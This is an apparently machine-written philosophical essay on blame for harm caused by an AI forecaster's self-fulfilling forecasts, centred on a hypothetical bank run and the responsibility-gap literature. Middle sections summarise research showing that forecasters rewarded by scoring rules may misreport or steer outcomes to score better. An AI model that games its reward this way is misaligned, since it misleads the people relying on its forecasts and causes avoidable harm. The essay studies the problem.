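# Who is to blame when an AI forecaster foresees that its forecast will cause harm?

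## How a forecast changes its outcome, and what blame requires

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true because of how people use it. Economists and sociologists have studied such forecasts for about a century, mostly to learn whether public predictions of social events can be accurate. An AI system that outputs probabilities can calculate in advance that its own forecast will cause harm, yet few people think software can be guilty of anything. This raises the moral question of who deserves the blame when the harm occurs.

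Here, the forecaster is an AI system that outputs probabilities of events and takes no other action. Its developers design and train it. The deployer is the organisation that puts it into service and publishes its forecasts or passes them on. A user is anyone who acts on a forecast.

### The bank case

A news service publishes an AI forecaster's probability that a certain bank will fail within a month. The bank is solvent, meaning its assets are worth more than it owes, but like most banks it has lent out much of its depositors' money and could not repay them all this week. If the service publishes no forecast, or one below 40%, depositors leave their money in the bank and the chance of failure is 5%. If it publishes a forecast of 40% or higher, they withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 98%.

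The reaction function, g, gives the true probability of an event once a forecast of it is public. Here it has only two values:

- g(p) = 5% when the published forecast p is below 40%
- g(p) = 98% when p is 40% or above

If the news service publishes 20%, the true chance is 5%, so the forecast is 15 points too high. If it publishes 60%, depositors run, the true chance becomes 98%, and the forecast is 38 points too low. A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still correct after its announcement, so that g(p) = p. In the bank case, 5% and 98% are both self-consistent, and no other forecast can be, because g takes only those two values.

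So two opposite forecasts would each be accurate, and a forecaster instructed only to be accurate has no reason to prefer either. Something else, which can be called the selection rule, has to determine which one it gives. Accuracy is also a poor guide to harm. The 20% forecast hurts nobody even though it is wrong, while the accurate 98% forecast adds 93 percentage points to the bank's chance of failing.

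The problem doesn't depend on the sharp threshold at 40%, which just keeps the arithmetic simple. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts the chance of a bank run, with readers who respond smoothly to the forecast. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that the true chance after publication equals the forecast. Other forecasts differ slightly from the true chance they produce. By the paper's formula, publishing 30% leads to a true chance of about 25%, and publishing 75% leads to about 77%.

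Computer scientists use the broader term performative prediction for any prediction that affects the outcome it is about. Such a prediction can prevent the outcome or help bring it about, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. When a model rates a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, the rating can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. If a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The paper also describes a loan applicant whose high predicted risk of default leads to a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The forecast in the bank case is self-fulfilling, like those about the dying patient and the borrower.

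### From Merton's bank to machine learning

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. He concluded that accurate economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) starts its history of the subject with him.

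In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton told a parable set in 1932 about the Last National Bank, which is sound and has plenty of ready cash. A rumour of insolvency spreads, depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue draws more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) credits Merton with coining the phrase and notes later names for the same thing, such as Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

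Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that provokes behaviour which then makes it true. The result is a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof of having been right all along. Merton's cure was to question the original false belief. That cure suits the rumour about the Last National Bank, which concerned the bank's present condition and was false when people first repeated it. It doesn't work on the 98% forecast, which is about next month and already takes its own effect into account, so it is never false. A depositor who checks the forecast will find no mistake, and nobody can blame the forecaster for inaccuracy.

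The first mathematical answers to Morgenstern came in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices and separated private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the underdog. All three asked when a public prediction can still come true. They found that at least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome has upper and lower limits and the reaction function is continuous, meaning it has no jumps.

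Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a drawing exercise. A square has the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side, and its diagonal marks where the two are equal. The reaction function is a curve drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square. The curve must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at any such point comes true after it is published.

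In the bank case, g jumps at 40%, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a self-consistent forecast. The two that exist do so only because each flat stretch of g happens to cross the diagonal. Neither would exist if the reaction were reversed, so that a regulator rescued the bank whenever the forecast reached 40% and otherwise did nothing. The risk of failure would be 5% with a rescue and 98% without one, so every forecast would be wrong because none would match the risk it produced.

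*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can, in a sense, overcome even this by randomising. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average across a large collection of statistical checks, however abruptly people react and without knowing the reaction function in advance. In the rescue example, the algorithm could publish 39.9% for about 38 banks in a hundred and 40% for the other 62. About 40 of the hundred would then fail, as forecast, although nearly all the failures would be among the 38. Any check too coarse to distinguish 39.9% from 40% would detect no error. Perdomo concludes that such forecasts are always achievable but often undesirable, since they can pass the checks while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Perdomo adds that someone who saw only the data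 might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was "just a great predictor". Similarly, the track record of the 98% forecast would look just like that of a forecaster that had found a real shortfall in the bank's accounts.

The word "performative" entered machine learning in 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues built a general framework for models whose predictions change the data they predict. Economists had already been dealing with the problem for decades, and one of their practical difficulties also applies to machine learning. According to Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, the 1954 results require the forecaster to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. A self-consistent forecast may therefore exist that no one can find. Palacio-Vera also distinguishes people who do the opposite of what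 they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same as others, such as depositors in a bank run. For the second group, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility.

The 98% forecast is self-consistent only because people believe the news service. If no one did, g would stay flat at 5%, and 5% would be the only self-consistent forecast. AI forecasters now have a record that could earn such belief. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that AI-amplified forecasts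 could make the events they predict more likely by swaying decision-makers, markets or public sentiment. As a forecaster becomes more accurate, more people believe it, so both its mistakes and its self-fulfilling forecasts have wider effects.

### Three kinds of forecaster

All this doesn't specify how the system arrives at the number. Three designs could produce the same 98% in very different ways.

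A blind forecaster contains no representation of its own influence. This is the default in machine learning, where, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, the usual theory assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the process generating the data. A blind forecaster trained on the past failures of solvent banks will probably output something near 5%, and will be right without any knowledge of how depositors react. But suppose it makes an error in assessing a balance sheet and outputs 45%. Depositors run and the bank fails. If the developers then retrain the system on the new data, similar banks look riskier and the next forecast rises. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that repeated retraining can, under certain conditions, settle at a point where the data no longer contradict the model, and they liken such points to echo chambers. Merton's reign of error can therefore last for years even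 though nothing in the system represents a bank run.

A forecaster that models its own influence has an estimate of g. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a forecast as one of the causes of the outcome, so its effect is something to learn from data. In the bank case, the system would estimate how depositors would respond to each possible number and how likely the bank would then be to fail. It would output a number that matches the chance of failure that publishing it would produce. Before it outputs 98%, it has calculated that publishing 98% will cause a run and that publishing 5% will not. "Foresight" here means only that calculation, and does not imply that the system wants the run, dreads it or has any other attitude to it.

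Developers have a legitimate reason to build such a system. A forecaster that ignores the effects of its own forecasts is unreliable when people act on them. Palacio-Vera's point about the reaction function applies to machines as much as to economists. To publish accurate numbers other than by luck, a forecaster has to know how the public will respond to them.

The remaining design is a forecaster whose outputs are selected for their influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's success into learning, which is fitting the world as it stands, and steering, which is pushing the world towards a state in which the model's errors are smaller. A training process that rewards both will favour outputs that steer. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse an expert, human or machine, who reports whatever number will earn the highest expected score under a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, an honest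 report earns the highest expected score as long as the forecast can't affect the event. When it can, they prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases with only one self-consistent forecast (one that matches the probability that results from reporting it) in which some other report scores higher. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best report short of complete certainty is almost never self-consistent. The expert may also gain by bringing about whichever outcome is easier to predict.

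Blame is hardest to assign when a forecaster models its own influence but was not selected for it. If a blind forecaster starts a run, nothing in the system represented the harm beforehand, and the inquiry is much like one into a faulty gauge. If training rewarded a forecaster for steering outcomes, investigators can ask why its developers chose that training. A forecaster that only models its influence falls between these cases. It computed the harm beforehand, but its calculation had no defect and its training did not reward causing the damage. It also fits the description of an oracle AI, a system that makes predictions and does not pursue goals of its own. Safety researchers proposed that design partly because it seemed safer than letting a machine act.

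### What blame requires

"Responsible" is a slippery word, and in the bank case several of its meanings come apart.

The least demanding sense of responsibility is causal. The 98% forecast caused the bank's failure in the sense that without it the chance of failure would have been 5%. Rumours and storms can cause harm in this sense too, though nobody blames a storm. Calling someone blameworthy makes the much stronger claim that they did wrong and that reproach or punishment would be fitting. A duty to explain requires more than causation but less than blame. An editor at the news service may owe depositors an account of why the number was published, even if it turns out that no one could have known better. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, and it can exist without blame, as when the law makes a dog's owner pay for a bite that no reasonable care would have prevented. A court order to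 pay the bank's shareholders would therefore not settle whether anybody did wrong.

The last two are easy to confuse. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) summarises, warned that searching for someone to pay can excuse everyone else, whereas accountability, or having to answer for what happened, extends to all who were involved.

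The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions for blame that most theories share. The control condition is that the person had suitable control over the outcome. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what the act would bring about. The third condition is that the person acted freely, without coercion. The first two matter most in the bank case.

Whether someone "should have known" that an act would cause harm depends partly on when they acted. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and saw it spread much faster than expected. Worms were new then, so it was fair to wonder whether the programmer had been negligent at all, but today nobody would accept the excuse that the speed was unexpected.

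In the bank case, the editor met one of the two conditions, control, because the editor could have withheld the number. But the editor may not have known that readers would panic at 40%. The developers controlled the training, perhaps a year earlier, but had never heard of this bank. Each depositor controlled only one account. In the hardest version of the case, only the forecaster's own calculation included the threshold, the run and the failure before they happened.

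The forecaster can be blamed only if it is a moral agent, a being whom others can properly blame or praise for what it does. According to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry last revised in 2023, most philosophers agree that current computers are not moral agents in this sense. Carissa Véliz points to their lack of sentience, while Bernd Stahl argues that they cannot reason morally because they don't understand the meaning of the information they process. Daniel Dennett held that a machine able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires could in principle bear moral responsibility. An estimate of g falls well short of such reflection, since it represents what depositors will do when they see a number but not whether a ruined bank is a bad thing.

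Suppose the forecaster calculates that a forecast of 98% will start a run on a solvent bank, the news service publishes that number, and the bank goes under. People would feel that someone ought to answer for this, as they would not after an earthquake, because the forecaster had calculated the harm beforehand and a different number would have avoided it. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone seems to be to blame for a harm but no one can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines open such gaps, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. A forecaster only states a probability, and other people decide what to do about it. If it foresaw the run but is not the kind of thing that can be blamed, does the blame pass to the developers, the deployer and the users, or does some of it fall on nobody?

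## The case that some blame is left unassigned

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), both concluded that machines can do harm for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow reasoned from what the machine is like, and a forecaster that only outputs numbers is not much like an autonomous weapon. Matthias's argument could more easily apply to the bank case because it rests on what people can know and control.

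### The operating manual

Matthias first argues that when an ordinary machine does damage, there is usually someone to blame because the machine has an operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so whoever switches it on can predict what will happen and accepts responsibility for it. If the machine does something the manual doesn't cover, the manufacturer is responsible instead. The manual doesn't have to be written down. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so someone who burns their house down with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

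On this account, people have control only if they know the particular facts surrounding what they do and can choose freely among alternatives. Sometimes nobody has it. If a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by remote control in a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, Matthias would blame no one. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

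He then gives the vehicle software that learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, estimates how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult parts. Suppose this vehicle also falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle chose its route using data it gathered after it landed. Neither the operator nor the programmer could have predicted the fall. Matthias gives similar examples of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor, and a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and injures a child.

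Put as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual gives the operator this control, and the manufacturer answers for whatever departs from the manual.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on data its makers never saw, so no manual can specify it.
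4. The operator can't make up for this by supervising the machine, because it has information the operator lacks or works too fast to follow.
5. Some harms therefore occur over which nobody had enough control, and nobody is to blame for them.

The third premise reflects a change in the programmer's job. The programmer of a conventional program writes every line and is responsible for any mistake in it. A practitioner quoted in *No One to Blame* (2026), a study of why accountability for AI fails, contrasts AI with traditional software, where one can say that line 300 of a particular file caused the problem. A neural network has no such line. Training produces a mass of numerical weights, and Matthias writes that the main way to find out what the network has learned is to give it inputs and look at the outputs. If the network keeps learning by trial and error while in use, errors are part of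 how it works. He says the programmer becomes a creator of "software organisms".

Lawyers still use the argument. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies it to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The developer can't predict what an agent will do, and the law can't hold the agent responsible, because the agent lacks legal personhood, intent or capacity. An agent may therefore commit a crime for which no one is responsible.

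### From a cancer diagnosis to a bank forecast

Of Matthias's examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer is the most like a forecaster. It learns to recognise cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies, and it is meant for places with no experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. It only outputs a diagnosis, which people then act on. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this also made false alarms more common, and a false alarm can cause a healthy person great expense and distress.

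Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm, because the programmer did everything possible to prevent the more dangerous mistake and everyone knew the machine's limits beforehand. Requiring an expert to check each result would not help, since the machine is meant for places that have no expert. Society as a whole chose to accept the risk.

The machine in this example doesn't need to have goals or make choices. Matthias also sets aside whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence, because the responsibility gap concerns the human side of the relationship. His argument might therefore apply to forecasters, depending on how well each premise holds for them.

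A forecaster's manual would presumably specify accuracy, meaning that about 98 in 100 of the events given a 98% chance happen. In the bank case, the forecaster met that specification. By the rule for candles, the news service that used it is therefore responsible, and there is no responsibility gap.

But the manual passes control to the operator only because it lets the operator predict what the machine will do. A promise of accuracy doesn't let the operator do that, because both 5% and 98% would be accurate once published. The news service can read the whole manual and still not know which number it will get, or whether the bank will survive. Matthias's reason for holding operators responsible therefore doesn't apply here, even though the machine stayed within its specification. Most of his examples involve a machine's mistakes, but the forecaster made none, and, as King and Mertens (2023)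 point out, a self-fulfilling prophecy produces no error signal to alert anyone.

The premise about learning fits less well. Developers can fix a forecaster's weights before it goes into service, so it need not learn while in use. More importantly, the lift and the Mars vehicle act before anyone can check what they will do, whereas an editor sees the forecaster's number before it is published. The editor who publishes it knows what the machine has done, but not what depositors will do if the number is 40% or higher. The editor would be just as uncertain about the depositors if the same number came from a pocket calculator, which does not learn.

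So the missing control is over people's reactions, and machine learning did not take it away. Matthias's definition still covers the case, because an editor who doesn't know about the threshold lacks one of the particular facts surrounding the decision to publish. The case is much more like the lift if the service publishes thousands of forecasts a day automatically, with no editor looking at them.

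His point about supervision applies here almost unchanged. He says that people can't supervise a machine that has an "informational advantage" over them, and gives car navigation computers, radar-based flight control and the cancer system as examples. An editor who could work out the bank's chance of failure unaided would not need the forecaster. The forecaster's advantage is also unusual. The editor probably realises that it has processed more information about banks, but may not realise that it has also processed information about the readers, and so may take 98% for a finding about the bank's accounts.

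But two of the excuses in the cancer example don't fit the people behind the forecaster. The programmer of the diagnostic system had biased it towards less harmful errors. Developers who train a forecaster for accuracy alone have done nothing comparable, because nothing in that training favours the harmless 5% over the ruinous 98%. Matthias also argues that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler ones can't handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis. A village without a pathologist does have a strong reason to accept a fallible machine, but a news service could stop publishing forecasts about banks without depriving anyone of medical care.

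The argument is weakest in a footnote, where Matthias admits that makers can predict their machines' behaviour statistically. He thinks this doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, that is "not a guarantee against errors".

Developers of forecasters have this kind of knowledge. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on building better AI forecasters, lists self-fulfilling predictions among the risks. Its example is an AI that predicts a recession and damages the economy by influencing investors' mood. Suppose the developers in the bank case knew that about one in ten thousand of their forecasts would start a needless run. By the footnote's standard, they would still know nothing useful about this bank. That is hard to accept as it stands, because blame does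 not require certainty of harm, and one could reply that knowingly taking a risk is enough.

Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote. He says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but that this is "a different point" from being responsible for the executive's missed meeting. If the distinction holds, the developers could be to blame for releasing a forecaster that occasionally starts a bank run, but there could still be nobody to blame for this particular bank's failure.

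### Why Sparrow's argument stops short of forecasters

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. Its computer has full information about the situation and the likely consequences, and there are reasons for the attack: perhaps guarding the prisoners would take too many resources, or killing them would frighten other troops. A human who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow goes through the candidates who might be charged instead.

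The programmers are to blame only if they were negligent, and they may not have been if they warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. A machine that learns and chooses for itself can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The officer who sent the aircraft out looks like a better candidate for blame, but Sparrow argues that if a future machine really chooses its own targets, the officer would be answering for decisions outside their control. He accepts that officers are responsible when a weapon is merely unpredictable. Artillery shells sometimes land off target, for example, and an officer who orders the guns to fire accepts that risk and answers for the deaths. Sparrow thinks the same applies to the autonomous weapons of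 2007.

The machine is the remaining candidate for blame. Sparrow holds that blaming something makes sense only if punishing it does, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. People would also have to take the machine's suffering seriously enough to feel they had gravely wronged it by punishing it if it turned out to be innocent. He sees no such machine in development and doubts there will ever be one.

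Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers to show how a being could be too independent for others to answer for it, yet unable to answer for itself. Children make their own decisions, so the commander who sends them into battle doesn't fully control them. Yet they don't understand the moral side of killing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons will probably fall somewhere between tools and full moral agents for the foreseeable future, though the edges of that middle category are blurred. He thinks it is wrong to use them at all, because an army that did would have to either hold no one responsible for unjust killings or punish officers for things they couldn't control.

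Sparrow puts machines in the middle region because their actions come from internal states that function as ends, or goals. A forecaster that models its own influence has an estimate of what a forecast of 98% will do to the bank, but it has no end that the bank's failure would serve. It still seems more like the aircraft than like anything in Matthias, because it makes no mistake and has calculated the consequences. Sparrow says in a note that the aircraft's "reasons" might just be the outcome of a complex calculation that an observer would describe as reasons.

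Sparrow holds that anything below the middle region plays only a causal part in the outcome, and that "if anyone is responsible" it is the person who put it in a position to play that part. In the bank case this means the news service, perhaps together with the developers. So on the best-known argument for responsibility gaps, there seems to be no gap here. But "if anyone" leaves a little room for one, because Sparrow doesn't say that someone is always responsible.

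The philosopher Peter Königs, quoted in Champagne (2025), sums up the standard view by saying that "it is the system's autonomy" that cancels people's responsibility. On this view, a forecaster without autonomy does not cancel anyone's responsibility.

A forecaster whose training rewarded influence is harder to classify, because an observer could reasonably say that it aims for predictable outcomes. This strengthens the case for placing it in the middle region, where a machine is too autonomous for its developers to be blamed but cannot be blamed itself. Strangely, developers would then have a better excuse for building the more dangerous machine. This would not much trouble Sparrow in the case of weapons, since he concludes that nobody should deploy them, but it is a very unattractive defence for the developers of a forecaster.

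Sparrow also discusses a machine that only informs. Fighter pilots have to make sense of a flood of radar data in seconds, and researchers were developing AI systems that would turn the data into moving icons showing whether each object was friend or foe, how much of a threat it posed and where it was likely to go next, which is a forecast. The pilot would decide whether to fire. Sparrow says that a version of his problem arises even here, because the pilot relies on decisions made by an AI. He asks, but doesn't answer, whether the pilot is still responsible if the information is wrong, "perhaps even 'deliberately' misleading".

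Under his own rule, most such displays would count as instruments, like an altimeter, because they have no goals. The people who built or installed them would then be responsible for their faults. The special difficulty he describes would arise only if a display could mislead on purpose.

The pilot's excuse, moreover, is that the information was wrong. The editor can't say that, because the 98% forecast was right. A closer parallel would be a display that marks an approaching plane as about to attack. The pilot turns to meet it, and the other crew, who had meant to fly past, see the turn and open fire. The warning was correct, but the pilot didn't know that it would come true only if the pilot reacted to it. The editor didn't know this about the forecast either. Because this excuse rests on ignorance, it fits Matthias's argument more than Sparrow's.

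Sparrow's ban would not extend to AI forecasters either. It rests on a rule of war that someone must be answerable for the deaths of enemies, and especially of civilians. Sparrow accepts that even in war, an isolated accident may leave nobody to blame. No such rule covers bank failures. If nobody is to blame for one, that is a drawback of publishing forecasts, but the benefits might outweigh it.

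### The analyst who said nothing

Matthias's argument, as applied to the bank, doesn't show that any blame was due, which it must do before it can show that blame is missing. It makes the failure look like the loss of the Mars vehicle, a misfortune that nobody could have foreseen, and people don't look for a culprit after that kind of accident. Sparrow's remark that a human who bombed the prisoners would face charges suggests a way to show that blame was due, by imagining a person in the machine's place.

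Suppose the news service employs a human analyst, who works out that a forecast of 98% will start a run on the bank and a forecast of 5% will not. The analyst knows that the editor publishes whatever number comes in, and submits 98% without comment. The bank fails. The editor has some excuse, having thought the analyst had found a shortfall in the bank's accounts. The analyst has no excuse, because the analyst knew about the run, controlled the number, and could have submitted the equally accurate 5% or explained the situation to the editor.

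Now replace the analyst with a forecaster that makes the same calculation and outputs the same number. The editor knows exactly as much as before. The strongest version of the case for unassigned blame is then:

1. An analyst who foresaw the run and submitted 98% anyway would be to blame for the bank's failure.
2. The forecaster makes the same calculation and outputs the same number.
3. The forecaster is not a moral agent, so it is not to blame.
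4. No person knows what the forecaster calculated, and nobody learned anything new when it replaced the analyst.
5. The blame that the analyst would have borne therefore falls on nobody.

On this argument, people may still bear some blame. The editor may have been careless to publish such a number without considering its likely effect, and the developers may have been careless to build a system that outputs a number with no warning. But carelessness is a lesser fault than knowingly ruining a bank. A pharmacist who mixes up two bottles may be to blame for a customer's death, but not in the way that a poisoner is. The blame left unassigned in the bank case is the difference between blame for carelessness and blame for knowingly causing the harm.

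The analyst may not be to blame. In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) discusses a very similar case, asking whether an economist who thinks a bank run is likely should keep quiet or has a responsibility to warn the public. One objection to keeping quiet comes from the philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard, who, Ortmann reports, hold that scientists who use their models to bring about particular outcomes deceive the public and impose their own values on it. On that view, an analyst who hands over a true number and leaves the consequences to others has behaved properly.

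This objection is serious when a bank is in real trouble, because depositors would want to know, and an analyst who stays silent protects the bank at their expense. The objection is much weaker when the bank is sound. Publishing the 98% forecast would warn people of a danger that exists only because of the warning. A 5% forecast would prove just as accurate if published, so the analyst can spare the bank without deceiving anyone. Ortmann's own position is that experts sometimes can't avoid such a choice and must then be able to justify the one they make, and it is difficult to think of a justification for choosing 98%.

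Forecasters don't do wrong merely by making a forecast that helps bring itself about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives Moore's law as an example of such a forecast. Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, chip makers adopted this as a shared timetable, and Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Few people would say he did wrong by publishing it. The analyst did wrong because the harm was foreseen and needless, so the argument applies only to forecasts that cause harm of that kind.

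Few people dispute the premise that the forecaster is not to blame. *No One to Blame* calls the forecaster's condition "moral incapacity" and says that better engineering won't remove it. One of its participants, an adviser on AI strategy, doubted there is any point in punishing a machine that can't be rehabilitated, which is close to Sparrow's view of punishment. Better engineering may even leave more blame unassigned, because as forecasters model their readers more accurately, more of the resulting harms will be ones that a system, but no person, calculated beforehand.

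A deeper objection is that the analyst is arguably to blame for indifference. The analyst saw that people would lose their savings and jobs, and didn't care enough to say so. The forecaster wasn't indifferent in this sense, because it couldn't have cared. If that is right, the second version of the story doesn't contain the wrong that the first one did, and no blame is left unassigned. Similarly, when a falling rock kills someone, no blame is left unassigned just because a murderer would have been guilty of the same killing.

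This is the best reply to the argument, and it is right that blame isn't a fixed quantity that someone has to bear. But unlike a rock, the forecaster has been given a job. The news service put it in a post where a human would have had a duty to speak up, and the forecaster can't have duties. A defender of the gap can say that what is missing is a person who decides with the facts in view. This answer draws attention to whoever decided not to put a person in the post, so the defender has to add that those people didn't know what would come of it either.

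The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that no person knows what the forecaster calculated, and that premise could easily fail. If even one engineer reads a log showing the threshold and the expected run, and still allows the forecast to be published, that engineer is in the same position as the analyst, and no blame is left unassigned.

### Which kind of gap this would be

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) complain that the debate treats several problems as one, and they distinguish four gaps that can occur independently. They class Matthias and Sparrow as "fatalists", who present the responsibility gap as new and impossible to close.

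| Gap | What goes wrong | Does the bank case open it? |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone suffers an avoidable wrong, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse | Yes, if the analyst argument works |
| Moral accountability | People can't explain their own actions to others, because they relied on a system they don't understand | At first, though an explanation may exist |
| Public accountability | Public bodies can't explain their decisions to citizens | Only if a public body publishes the forecast |
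| Active responsibility | People who build or use the system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't or won't carry it out | Probably, and it helps to cause the culpability gap |

The analyst argument is about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that gaps of this kind are older than AI, since in a large bureaucracy many people can each contribute a little to a harm that none of them could have predicted. The bank case differs because the forecaster, which is not a person, has put together all the information that a bureaucracy might leave split between clerks, with one knowing how nervous the depositors are and another knowing what is about to be published.

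They also explain why such gaps matter. People who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to get compensation, and the public may turn its anger on a scapegoat. In the bank case, the likely scapegoat is the editor, who made the last visible decision. Liability without fault could solve the compensation problem but not the other two.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the problem of moral accountability with a doctor who uses an AI system for a diagnosis and can't tell the patient the reasons for it. An editor who can't say why the forecast was 98% has the same problem. But a forecaster that models its own influence contains the information for a short explanation, that the number is high because publishing it will cause a run. If engineers can extract that explanation after the bank has failed, the editor can tell depositors what happened. This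 would help with moral accountability but not with culpability, because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note, being able to understand a system after the fact doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted its behaviour.

A private news service has no duty of public accountability in their sense, which belongs to politicians, civil servants and others with a public function. A banking regulator that published the forecasts would have this duty. If it had bought the system from a private company, much of its discretion would pass to the company's engineers and data analysts, whose work citizens rarely see and who might refuse to disclose how the system operates.

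Active responsibility is the duty to prevent future harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe two ways it can fail. A technology manager may believe that limiting a product's bad effects is somebody else's job. Or people may know their duty but lack the training or the will to carry it out, like soldiers with a new weapon who know the law but give in to pressure from their superiors.

Both failures seem to occur in forecasting. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that systems whose predictions shape the world place new responsibilities on developers, deployers and regulators, and that algorithmic fairness researchers have paid little attention to them. Developers' papers do recognise the danger, but *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* mostly calls for further research on it.

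Khosrowi and van Basshuysen's *Making a Murderer* proposes a concrete duty for the developers and users of tools that courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit further crimes. They must make sure that such a tool predicts only behaviour that doesn't depend on the prediction, and they must answer for any harm that results if it doesn't. A bank forecaster built to that rule would leave out the run that its own forecast would cause. It would output 5%, and the bank would survive. The developers in the bank case could therefore have avoided the harm without knowing anything about this bank, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance.

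Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a condition called tracing, which is meant to prevent culpability gaps. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person in the chain of design and use must know well enough what the system can and can't do, and understand that others may rightly hold them to account for its behaviour. The news service could meet this condition by appointing an editor and teaching them that forecasts sometimes start bank runs. The editor would still not know that publishing 98% on this morning was going to ruin this bank. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci hold that such general knowledge can be enough to make a person culpable, while for Matthias it is just another statistical fact, like the fact that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly.

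## The case that developers, deployers and users bear it all

Critics of Matthias and Sparrow agree that learning machines are hard to predict, but deny that this excuses anyone. A driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian is to blame even without knowing who would be crossing. The critics say much the same about people who build or use machines they can't predict in detail. If the critics are right, people bear all the blame for the bank's failure.

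### Knowing the risk is enough

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues against Matthias and Sparrow using the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver couldn't control the car at that moment and hadn't known a seizure was coming, yet few people, according to the chapter, would deny that the driver is responsible. The driver knew a seizure was possible, could weigh that risk against the wish to drive, and chose to drive. As the chapter reads them, Matthias and Sparrow require people to have control over a course of events while it unfolds. The driver's case suggests that control over whether to start it is enough, provided the person knew what sort of thing might go wrong.

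People know what kinds of harm most machines can cause. The owner of a self-driving car can't tell when or where it will crash, but everyone knows that cars hit cyclists. An owner who didn't know this would be at fault for not knowing, since anyone who uses such a machine has a duty to consider what it might do.

Recklessness is knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as the driver with epilepsy did. Negligence is failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonably careful person would have dealt with. Neither requires foreseeing the particular harm, and this point is central to the no-gap view. On that view, the editor and the developers can be at fault even if they didn't know that the 98% forecast would ruin this bank. It is enough that they knew, or should have known, that forecasts can cause this kind of harm.

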